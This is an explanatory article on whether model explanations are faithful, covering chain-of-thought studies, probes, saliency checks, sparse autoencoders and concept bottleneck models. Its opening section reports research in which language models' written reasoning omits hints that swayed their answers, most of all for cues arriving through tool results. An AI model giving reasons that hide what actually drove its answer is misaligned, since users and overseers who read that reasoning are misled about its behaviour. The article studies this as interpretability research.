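# When a bottleneck makes a model's explanations faithful

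## Faithful explanations, plausible explanations and bottlenecks

Machine-learning models often come with explanations of their outputs, such as a paragraph of reasons, a picture with the important region highlighted, or a list of concepts with a number for each. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what in the model's computation produced the output. Many explanations are unfaithful, and readers usually cannot tell, because an unfaithful explanation can be just as convincing as a faithful one. One proposed remedy is to build the model around a bottleneck, an intermediate stage that a person can read and that the designer intends as the only route from input to output.

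### Reasons that leave out the cause

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models hard reasoning questions and added a biasing hint to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models wrote out their reasoning step by step, a format known as chain of thought, before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the hints systematically shifted the answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. When a hint moved a model from answer A to B, the reader saw only a tidy argument for B.

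This is usually called post-hoc rationalisation, which means giving a reason after the output when that reason did not produce it. The term fits a chain of thought only loosely, because the reasons are written before the answer. Calling them post-hoc means claiming that the hint had already fixed the answer and the argument merely leads up to it.

The test now follows a standard procedure, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes. The experimenter records the model's answer to a question, then asks it again with a hint in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The hint always names an option the model did not choose the first time. Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option count, and another language model reads the chain of thought in those cases to judge whether it mentions the hint. On three small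 models, the reasoning omitted the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, do better, though not reliably. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned the cue more often than ordinary models, which rarely did, but that the rate varied widely between kinds of cue. In the same year, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 39.7% of the relevant cases, and the best in 89.9%. These rates depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results as much as 12.9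 percentage points apart. Someone who sees only the final answer is even less likely to learn about the hint, because by a keyword count about 28.6% of the answer texts acknowledged it, compared with about 87.5% of the reasoning traces.

How often a model's reasoning discloses the influence of a hint also depends on where the hint comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) replaced answer hints with user preferences, such as a political leaning. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as an agent might find it in someone's email. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through the tool, by 8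 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it outright.

Zaman and Srivastava argue, however, that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because any short text must leave out most of a large distributed computation. To test this, they sampled many chains of thought for each question. If compression causes the omission, some of the samples should mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples was close to 90%. Extra samples hardly raised this chance for hints given as metadata or as black squares beside the correct option. Their argument therefore holds for some hints and some models. Even in those cases, someone who reads only one explanation, with the hint left out, does not learn why the model answered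 B.

### Why approval is no evidence

The terms "plausible" and "faithful", as used here, come largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on systems that process natural language. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a developer adds a text generator to a classifier and trains it on explanations that people wrote. The generator will produce the kind of explanation people give for such answers, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome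 in that case, since the judge will act on it.

Asking people whether an explanation is good cannot test its faithfulness. Anyone able to compare the explanation with the model's actual computation would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Everyone else can only compare it with how they would have reasoned, which measures plausibility. Scoring explanations against reasons that human annotators wrote in advance has the same problem. A faithful explanation of a stupid mistake should look stupid, so both methods would tend to score it poorly.

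An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours the supposedly important words in a text. When the model's output is right, the system colours random content words; when the output is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the outputs that come with coloured content words, and they make better decisions as a result, even though every colouring is false as an account of what the model relied on.

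*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of the same difficulty. Du and colleagues cut off a model's chain of thought after each step, let the model finish from there many times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters if adding it changes that share. In one geometry problem, the model stopped twice to look for a mistake, in nearly the same words. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurement. Because the judges were not people, this is only indirect evidence about human readers, though it is hard to see what information a person would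 have had that the judges lacked.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simple enough for a person to understand is an approximation, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone will always find an input on which it is wrong. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

### Explaining a model after training

Most explanation methods start from a model already trained to give accurate outputs, then search inside it for something readable.

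A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and predicts from them some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence. If the probe succeeds, the property is present in the activations. But Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the probe may pick up features the model ignores, because it learns separately from the model. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word representations, and accuracy fell to between 60% and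 63% when the models started from random ones.

These are old and small models, but the result has held up in newer architectures. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could detect how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions that carried this depth information did not reduce the harder models' accuracy. Blocking the model's attention to the one bracket it had to match reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about one. Further experiments suggested that the depth information plays some part in steering attention. Still, the probe could not have shown whether the model depended on depth or on attention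 to the matching bracket.

Input attributions score how important each part of the input is. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input. For a model that computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether attribution maps for image models also change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. A companion test retrained the model on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. The rest highlighted much the same sensible-looking region of a handwritten zero even when the network's predictions were no better than chance. A map can trace the shape of the zero from the image alone, regardless of how the network uses it. Other methods delete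 a word or an image patch and measure the change in the output, but a model that has never been given inputs with missing parts may respond to the gap itself.

Sparse autoencoders are a more recent tool for studying the model's interior. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation vector x as an approximate sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the coefficients z are zero. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active directions, which does not guarantee that the directions are the units the model computes with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which key parts stayed at or near random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability,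 against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model itself, and the features could still score about as well. These results undermine the usual evidence that a trained autoencoder's features are meaningful, though they don't prove that the features are meaningless.

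Combining probes with autoencoders does not guarantee a faithful explanation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements into autoencoder features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. Finding the features that do requires intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and watching the output. Even a successful intervention can mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe an edit that changed a model's answer by activating a previously dormant route.

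A model can therefore contain information it doesn't use, and all three kinds of method are prone to reporting that information anyway. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute this to ordinary training, which rewards correct outputs but gives the model no reason to compute them from anything a person could name. They work at Guide Labs, which builds inherently interpretable models, so they have a stake in this explanation. However, the experiments above, most of them by people without that stake, point to the same conclusion.

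### Putting a readable stage inside the model

The alternative is to choose the readable variables before training and make the model compute its output from them. In a concept bottleneck model, these variables are concepts, properties a person can name, each represented by a number inside the model. A concept encoder computes the concept values c = g(x) from the input x, and a predictor computes the output f(c) from those values, without direct access to x. Other bottlenecks have the same layout but replace the concept values with something else, such as words selected from the input or a written argument.

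For example, a model might use three concepts to sort photographs of birds into goldfinches and crows. The numbers in this example are invented. For one photograph, the encoder produces the values in the second column. The predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results.

| Concept | Value | Goldfinch: weight × value | Crow: weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| black wings | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |
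| yellow breast | 0.8 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | −4 × 0.8 = −3.2 |
| thick beak | 0.1 | −4 × 0.1 = −0.4 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |
| **Logit** | | **3.8** | **−0.4** |

The totals are logits, the scores a model gives its possible outputs before converting those scores into probabilities. Here the probabilities are about 98.5% for goldfinch and 1.5% for crow. The entries above each total form a concept attribution. They show how much each concept contributed, and they add up to the logit exactly. We can also use them to predict the effect of an intervention. If we set "yellow breast" to zero by hand, the goldfinch logit drops to 1.4 and the crow logit rises to 2.8, so the model now answers "crow" with a probability of about 80%. We could not make such a prediction from a probe for yellow breasts on an ordinary network.

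People's hope for this design rests on two works. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued for models that are interpretable by construction, because their explanations would be more faithful than any made afterwards for a black box. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues turned this idea into the concept bottleneck. If the model computes its output only from the readable stage, then that stage is part of the computation, and people can read it to see what the output came from.

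Jacovi and Goldberg write that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any explanation made after training. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a model draws on each word. Researchers treated these as an explanation built into the model until later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

For a bottleneck, the claim raises three questions. The first is whether everything passes through the stage. If the predictor also gets some of the photograph by a side path, the table no longer accounts for the output. The second is whether each part represents only what it is named for. The number for "yellow breast" might also carry other information that helps tell the birds apart, a fault known as leakage, and the name would then describe only some of what the number did. The third is what produced the values. The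 concept encoder is usually an ordinary neural network, as opaque as any other. It may have reached 0.8 for "yellow breast" because of yellow feathers, or because of a garden feeder that stood beside most of the goldfinches in the training photographs, and the table would look the same in both cases.

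## Setting the conditions for a faithful explanation

Suppose a lender's model converts each loan application into values for three concepts, income, tenancy (how long the applicant has lived at one address) and missed payments, and computes its decision from those values. Before anyone can call the model's explanations faithful, they have to say what would count as evidence against that claim. Madsen and colleagues set out five conditions that people can check separately.

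They treat a concept as a pair. One half is the model's variable, the number or vector it computes with. The other is a card for human readers, with a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. Either half can be faulty, or the two may not match.

### Five conditions

The definition applies to a particular kind of attribution and a particular set of interventions. It also needs two numbers chosen in advance, an error tolerance ξ and a minimum coverage ζ. The conditions are:

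1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: a person can use the attribution to work out the effect of an intervention before running the model, with an error of at most ξ.
3. Validity: the interventions put the model in states that its training covered.
4. Interpretation: each card accurately describes what its variable encodes.
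5. Coverage: the attributed variables account for at least the share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

Agreement has a formula. Let Δℓ be the change in the logit that we observe when we run the model with the intervention and compare it with the normal run. Let Δ̂ℓ be the change we calculated beforehand from the attribution scores alone. Agreement requires

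|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ.

This test can show that an explanation is wrong. The depth information that probes found in the bracket-closing transformers would have failed it, since removing that information did not make the harder models less accurate.

We need the validity condition because a model will produce output for any input, however absurd. We can set "missed payments" to −5 and the predictor will return a logit, but no applicant has missed minus five payments, so we learn nothing about lending from the result. For concept values, Madsen and colleagues accept edits within the range that the model has produced or that training sampled. For deleted words, they require the model to have been trained on text with words masked out.

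Staying in range is harder than it sounds because many concept bottleneck models feed the predictor an unbounded score for each concept, so someone who wants to set "yellow breast" to "present" has to choose a number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual practice, which is to use the 95th percentile of the scores in the data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Both numbers are in range, but they are not what the model typically computes for birds with and without the feature, and the paper shows that the practice conflicts with the rules of probability. Checking each number separately also allows combinations that never occur, such as a bird with every feature of a crow and a bright yellow breast.

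The definition is deliberately narrow. A model can meet it for one set of interventions but not another, and Madsen and colleagues say that it does not provide guarantees about every neuron in the network.

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness. All three concern the variable and its effect on the output, so we could test them without the variable's label. If the explanation listed only a contribution of −0.9 from variable 17, we could still set variable 17 to zero and see whether the logit rose by 0.9.

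Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which concerns what a human reader takes away. Interpretation belongs here because it compares the variable with its card. Coverage is a less obvious fit because we calculate it from the logit without reading any labels. We include it because a list of concepts can be correct in every entry and still describe only 3% of the prediction, which leaves the reader knowing almost nothing about why the model decided as it did.

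Leakage shows why the two groups need separate names. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Setting it to zero changes the output by exactly the amount in the attribution, so the explanation is causally faithful, but the label covers only part of what the variable encodes. The same could happen in lending if the tenancy value also carried information about the applicant's neighbourhood. An auditor looking for discrimination by neighbourhood would see "tenancy +0.5", which gives the correct effect but doesn't mention neighbourhood. Probes are prone to the opposite failure, in which the label is correct but the variable has no effect on the output.

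Other papers use "faithful" for only part of this list, or for something else. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls the part of the model that computes concept values faithful if it comes as close as possible to the true concepts on the data the model is for. This is close to interpretation and makes no claim about the output. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) trains one network to pick a few concepts and another to classify from them, while an adversary picks concepts meant to mislead the classifier. It counts explanations as faithful when the picked concepts carry nearly all the available information about the class and the adversary fails. The paper explicitly says that this is not a causal guarantee. When a paper claims faithful explanations, it is therefore worth checking which of these properties it tested.

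### Why a linear predictor gives exact agreement

A linear predictor computes a weighted sum, as in the bird example. With a residual ρ for whatever the concepts leave out, the logit is

ℓ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + ρ.

Here cᵢ is the value of concept i and wᵢ its weight, so its contribution is φᵢ = wᵢcᵢ. Now change cᵢ to a new value cᵢ′ and hold everything else fixed. All the other terms appear both before and after the change, so they cancel, and the observed change is

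Δℓ = wᵢcᵢ′ − wᵢcᵢ = wᵢ(cᵢ′ − cᵢ).

We can calculate the change from the attribution because each contribution φᵢ is proportional to its concept value cᵢ. The calculated change is φᵢ(cᵢ′/cᵢ − 1), which equals wᵢ(cᵢ′ − cᵢ). The two changes are identical, so agreement holds with ξ = 0. When several concepts are edited, their changes add up. The calculation fails only when a concept's value is already zero. Its contribution is then zero too, so we need the weight to calculate the effect of adding the concept.

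With invented numbers, one loan application might come out like this:

| Part | Contribution to the logit for "approve" |
|---|---|
| income | +1.2 |
| tenancy | +0.5 |
| missed payments | −0.9 |
| residual | +0.4 |
| **Logit** | **1.2** |

A logit of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. If we remove missed payments, the logit must become 1.2 − (−0.9) = 2.1, and the probability must rise to about 0.89. We can calculate both new values before running the model again.

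The contributions add up in logits but not in probabilities. Here an extra 0.9 raises the probability by 12 percentage points. For an applicant whose logit goes from −0.45 to +0.45, the same 0.9 raises the probability by 22 points. A statement such as "missed payments changed this applicant's probability by 12 points" is therefore true only given everything else in the application.

The calculation also depends on holding the residual fixed, which is easy to get wrong under some definitions of the residual. Madsen and colleagues define it as whatever remains of the model's hidden vector after subtracting the concepts. If a program removed missed payments and then recalculated the residual by this definition, the residual would go from +0.4 to −0.5 and the logit would return to 1.2, so the edit would have no effect.

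We calculate the coverage of the loan decision from the magnitudes of the contributions. The concepts have magnitudes of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 2.6. With the residual the total is 3.0, so coverage is 2.6/3.0, or 87%. Ignoring signs prevents a share of more than 100% when large contributions cancel, but it also lets canceling contributions inflate coverage. If we added two concepts that contributed +5.0 and −5.0, coverage would rise to 97%, although the logit and the residual would not change.

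Madsen and colleagues use a slightly different formula. They add up the signed contributions from all named concepts, then take the absolute value of the sum. For the loan, that gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. They do the same for a second group of concepts, which their model learns without names, and count that group as covered too. Any coverage figure therefore needs its formula beside it, and readers need to know how much of the figure comes from concepts a person can name.

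### What is lost when concepts interact

A linear predictor cannot express a rule like "a long tenancy only helps if the applicant has a steady income". A nonlinear predictor can, but then the effect of one concept depends on the values of the others. A small function from *Shapley Sets* (2023) shows the trouble this causes:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 2x₂x₃.

When all three inputs are 1, the output is 3. The input x₁ contributes 1, but there is no obvious way to divide the other 2 between x₂ and x₃, since neither has any effect without the other.

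Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, analyse three common rules for dividing an output among concepts. Insertion adds one concept when all the concepts start at zero, occlusion removes one when all are in place, and gradient-times-input multiplies each concept value by the output's sensitivity to it. They prove that all three rules give exactly wᵢcᵢ when the predictor is linear, with or without an added constant. The rules give different results for the function above. The table also includes the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a concept's effect over every possible order of adding the concepts.

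| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum (output is 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only the Shapley value gives the right total, so many people treat it as the fair answer. But it gives all three inputs the same score, even though *Shapley Sets* points out that changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁. In general, Shapley values divide each interaction evenly among the concepts involved. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that quite different functions can therefore have the same scores, and that a concept can score zero while taking part in several interactions with opposite signs. The Shapley value is the only one that satisfies a certain set of three axioms, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature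 importance measures* (2020) shows that dropping any one of them allows other ways to divide the total.

No list of three scores can satisfy agreement exactly here. Removing either x₂ or x₃ alone lowers the output by 2, so each needs a score of 2. But removing both also lowers the output by only 2, so their scores must add up to 2. The best compromise gives each a score of 4/3, which is wrong by 2/3 for all three removals. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves a related general result, that SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, is reliable across a class of models only if none of them contains interactions.

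A designer could still use a nonlinear predictor and accept some error. Kůr and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the contributions can be from adding up, based on how sharply the function curves. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods of splitting its internal activations into concepts. Four of the methods rebuild the activations linearly, and with these the contributions added up to the rebuilt model's output, apart from rounding. With the fifth, which is nonlinear, the limit on the total error was hundreds to thousands of times larger than the actual error. The limit is correct but too loose to be much use, so finding ξ for a nonlinear predictor requires running the interventions and measuring it.

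Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that a predictor should have a form its user can reason about. In their example, a model tends to give a positive answer when exactly one of two conditions holds. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, but a researcher who can also reason about a function with a bend in it can. On this view, an arbitrary neural network is not an acceptable predictor even if its inputs are perfectly named concepts. They acknowledge that linear predictors are often weak classifiers, so choosing one can reduce accuracy.

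### Exactness without meaning

A concept bottleneck with a linear predictor explains its outputs exactly "by construction", as people often say, but nearly every modern neural network has the same property.

Most networks end in a linear layer. The last hidden vector h holds the network's final internal numbers, and the logit for an output y is the product hᵀw, where w is the list of weights for y. Choose any set of perpendicular directions q₁, …, q_d, each of length one, with as many directions as h has numbers. Mathematicians call this an orthonormal basis. We can always write h as a sum of its components along these directions, and the logit splits accordingly:

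ℓ = (q₁ᵀh)(q₁ᵀw) + (q₂ᵀh)(q₂ᵀw) + … + (q_dᵀh)(q_dᵀw).

This sum is exact. We could pick the directions at random, call the first one "income" and the second "tenancy", and have a table that looked just like the loan table.

Suppose a network has only two hidden numbers, h = (2, 1), and weights w = (1, −0.8). The contributions are +2.0 and −0.8, and the logit is 1.2. If we rotate the directions by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the contributions become +0.3 and +0.9. The logit is still 1.2, but nothing counts against the output any more. We could even point the first direction along w, and then a single "concept" would account for the entire logit.

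The rotated numbers can also satisfy nativeness if we rotate the network itself. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) does this by replacing h with Oh and the output weights W with WOᵀ, where O is the rotation. The product is WOᵀOh = Wh, so every logit stays the same. As long as the preceding layer can absorb the rotation into its own weights, we get a second network that behaves identically to the original but computes with the rotated numbers.

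*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) rotates a tiny network in this way. In the original, one hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, another would affect the output but never varies, and a third carries the whole signal from input to output. In the rotated version, a direction that mixes the first two units carries the whole signal instead. So a decomposition of the last layer can be exact without determining which parts of the network are active.

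People also use exact splits of ordinary language models. *DePass* (2025) divides the final hidden vector into one part for each word or word fragment in the input, and the parts' contributions add up exactly to the logit. The method requires no concept bottleneck or special training.

A model that uses random directions can even be accurate. Schmalwasser and colleagues consider inserting a layer of "concepts", each a random combination of activations, into a trained image classifier. They assume that the activations vary in only m independent directions. With at least m random concepts, a predictor can then recover the original activations and reproduce the classifier's outputs exactly. When the concept values are plain weighted sums of the activations, the predictor's logits are linear in those values, so each concept gets an exact contribution even though it is meaningless. In their experiments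 on standard image datasets, random concepts reached competitive accuracy.

These random concepts lie on the path to the output, so they satisfy nativeness. The predictor is linear, so they satisfy agreement with ξ = 0, and there is no residual, so coverage is 100%. Keeping the edits within the observed range also satisfies validity by the range test. Interpretation is the only condition that fails. Because noise can meet the other four conditions as well as a good set of concepts can, justifying an explanation depends mostly on interpretation, which algebra cannot help establish. Kůr and colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorems, which concern recovering outputs, and they leave the meaning of the concepts for separate evaluation.

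A well-made concept bottleneck still has an advantage over a random basis, because its designer chooses the names before training and trains each value to match its name. To show that this advantage is real, someone has to test the values against the concepts.

### What the concepts must screen off

The five conditions do not directly say that everything passes through the concepts. A separate condition does. The concepts screen off the input from the output if, once we know the concept values, the input tells us nothing more about the output. In the notation of information theory,

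I(Y; X | C) = 0,

where X is the input, C the concept values and Y the model's output. The expression measures how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y when we already know C. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call an output that meets this condition conditionally interpretable.

When concepts screen off the input, a person can study the predictor without going back to the input. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and nobody could check the model's answer on all of them. If ten yes-or-no concepts screen off the image, there are only 1,024 cases to check. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) extends this idea to each step of a computation, which we can understand from its immediate inputs without interpreting the layers below. We then know how the model gets from concept values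 to an output, though not how it arrived at those values.

Screening off holds automatically if the predictor receives only concept values, but it can fail if there is also a residual channel. Two applicants might have the same income, tenancy and missed payments but residuals of +0.4 and −1.0. The model would approve the first, with a logit of 1.2, and reject the second, with a logit of −0.2, and the concepts could not explain the difference. Coverage does not measure this directly. A residual of +0.4 for every applicant would lower coverage, but applicants with the same concept values would still get the same logit. A residual that was usually tiny could still decide borderline cases.

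This condition is easy to confuse with a similar one about the true answer. The concepts may fully determine the model's output while omitting something that matters for whether the applicant will repay. A designer can make the output depend only on the concepts but has no such control over repayment. The concepts screen off the true answer only if the set is complete, which depends on both the world and the choice of concepts.

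Screening off also places no limit on what a concept value contains. Almudévar and colleagues point out that ordinary training asks each value to be good enough to predict its concept, and that a value could encode the entire input and still pass. In that case the concepts would screen off the input trivially, because they would be a copy of it. The authors therefore propose a stricter condition for each concept separately:

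I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0.

Here Zⱼ is the number inside the model, and Cⱼ is the true state of the concept it is named after. Once we know whether the bird has a yellow breast, we should learn nothing more about the number from the photograph. This is a precise definition of a value with no leakage.

The condition is also very demanding. If the concept encoder has no randomness, it must give one value to every bird with a yellow breast and another to every bird without one. A slightly higher value for a brighter yellow would break the condition, and so would a value of 0.6 that reflects uncertainty about a blurred photograph. Real models will only approximate the condition, so a later section covers leakage measures, which estimate how much extra information each value carries.

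### Who or what secures each condition

Madsen and colleagues trace the five conditions to separate design choices. The bottleneck provides nativeness and makes agreement possible. Training on inputs with missing parts makes deleting those parts later valid. Concept labels provide a target for interpretation, and extra penalties during training keep the residual from dominating the prediction. Removing the residual channel would automatically bring coverage to 100%, but the team kept it in their own language model because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

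The architecture alone does little to guarantee validity. The team steered that same model by adding concept directions to its hidden vectors at several layers, an edit not used in training, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. The table below sorts the conditions by how far the architecture alone can guarantee them, and adds both forms of screening off.

| Condition | Secured by the architecture | Depends on training and data | Someone must measure |
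|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | Yes, if the predictor computes the output from the concept values | – | – |
| Agreement | Exact for a linear predictor, with all other values held fixed | How strongly concepts interact in a nonlinear predictor | The error ξ for nonlinear predictors and for edits in earlier layers |
| Validity | No | Whether training included the edited states | Whether the edited values, and their combinations, occur in the data |
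| Interpretation | No | Concept labels, and training that ties values to them | Whether each value matches its name |
| Coverage | 100% if there is no residual channel | Penalties that keep the residual small | The share on new inputs, and how much of it comes from named concepts |
| Concepts screen off the input from the output | Yes, if there is no residual channel | How far the predictor relies on the residual | Whether outputs differ when the concept values are equal |
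| The true concept screens off the input from its value | No | Training that removes extra information | How much extra information each value carries |

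## Building and training a concept bottleneck

Most builders still start from the recipe in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). They resize one layer of an ordinary neural network so that it holds one number per concept, and train each number to match its concept. Every training example needs an input (such as a photograph of a bird), annotations of which concepts are present, and the correct answer. After training, the model computes the concept values itself, without annotations.

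### Two losses and three training schemes

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. A concept bottleneck model has two losses. The concept loss L_C compares the concept values g(x) with the annotations a, and the task loss L_Y compares the output f(g(x)) with the correct answer y. For a yes-or-no concept such as "yellow breast", the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the annotated answer. This loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.30 when p is 0.1.

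Koh and colleagues compare three ways to use these losses. Independent training fits the two parts separately: the concept encoder learns to predict annotations from photographs, and the predictor learns to predict species from the annotations, without seeing any of the encoder's output. Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then freezes it and fits the predictor to the values the encoder produces. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

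L_Y + λL_C,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer means nothing in particular. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

An independently trained predictor learns only from annotations, so "yellow breast" has the meaning the annotators gave it. But in use, the predictor receives the encoder's uncertain and sometimes mistaken values, which it was not trained on. A sequentially trained predictor can adapt to them, for instance by giving less weight to concepts the encoder often gets wrong. Joint training also changes the encoder. If a higher value for "yellow breast" would help separate two species, the task loss pushes the value up whether or not the breast is yellow. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) accordingly rates independent training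 best for preserving the concepts' meaning and treats sequential training as a compromise.

### The original bird and knee experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on two tasks. The networks are old now, but the comparison remains the reference point for later work. The bird task used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts and a linear predictor. The medical task used 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 people, with ten graded concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small nonlinear network that estimated the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

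| Training | Error in knee grade | Error in knee concepts | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The knee columns give root mean square errors, with the concepts measured in standard deviations. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. On the bird task, joint training lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other two schemes lowered it by between 6 and 7.

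To see why a bottleneck might help, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which both parts are linear regressions. Excess error is the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. With a very large training set, they show that the bottleneck's excess error, divided by that of a direct regression, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input dimensions, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the noise in the concepts and in the answer. If k/d is 0.01 and the concepts have a tenth of the answer's noise, the ratio is at most 0.10. A few precisely annotated concepts can therefore make learning easier, provided they are enough for the task.

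They also tested whether a model might recognise a bird by its surroundings, as in the garden feeder example. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so "black wings" appeared in front of many backgrounds during training and the encoder was less likely to associate it with any one of them. The bottleneck did not remove the problem, though, and about 7% of its concept values were now wrong.

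A model can have low concept errors on the original photographs without detecting each concept in the image. A single non-expert crowdworker annotated each bird, and Koh and colleagues cleaned up the annotations by giving every bird the majority annotation for its species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even one whose wings are out of the frame. A model can then score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak.

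### Correcting concept values by hand

A concept bottleneck lets a person correct the encoder's output. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur in the knee is only an image artefact can replace that concept value and rerun the predictor without retraining. This is an intervention on the model, in the previous section's sense, made to improve the answer. Koh and colleagues point out that if swelling merely accompanied arthritis, correcting the "swelling" value could still improve the diagnosis, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

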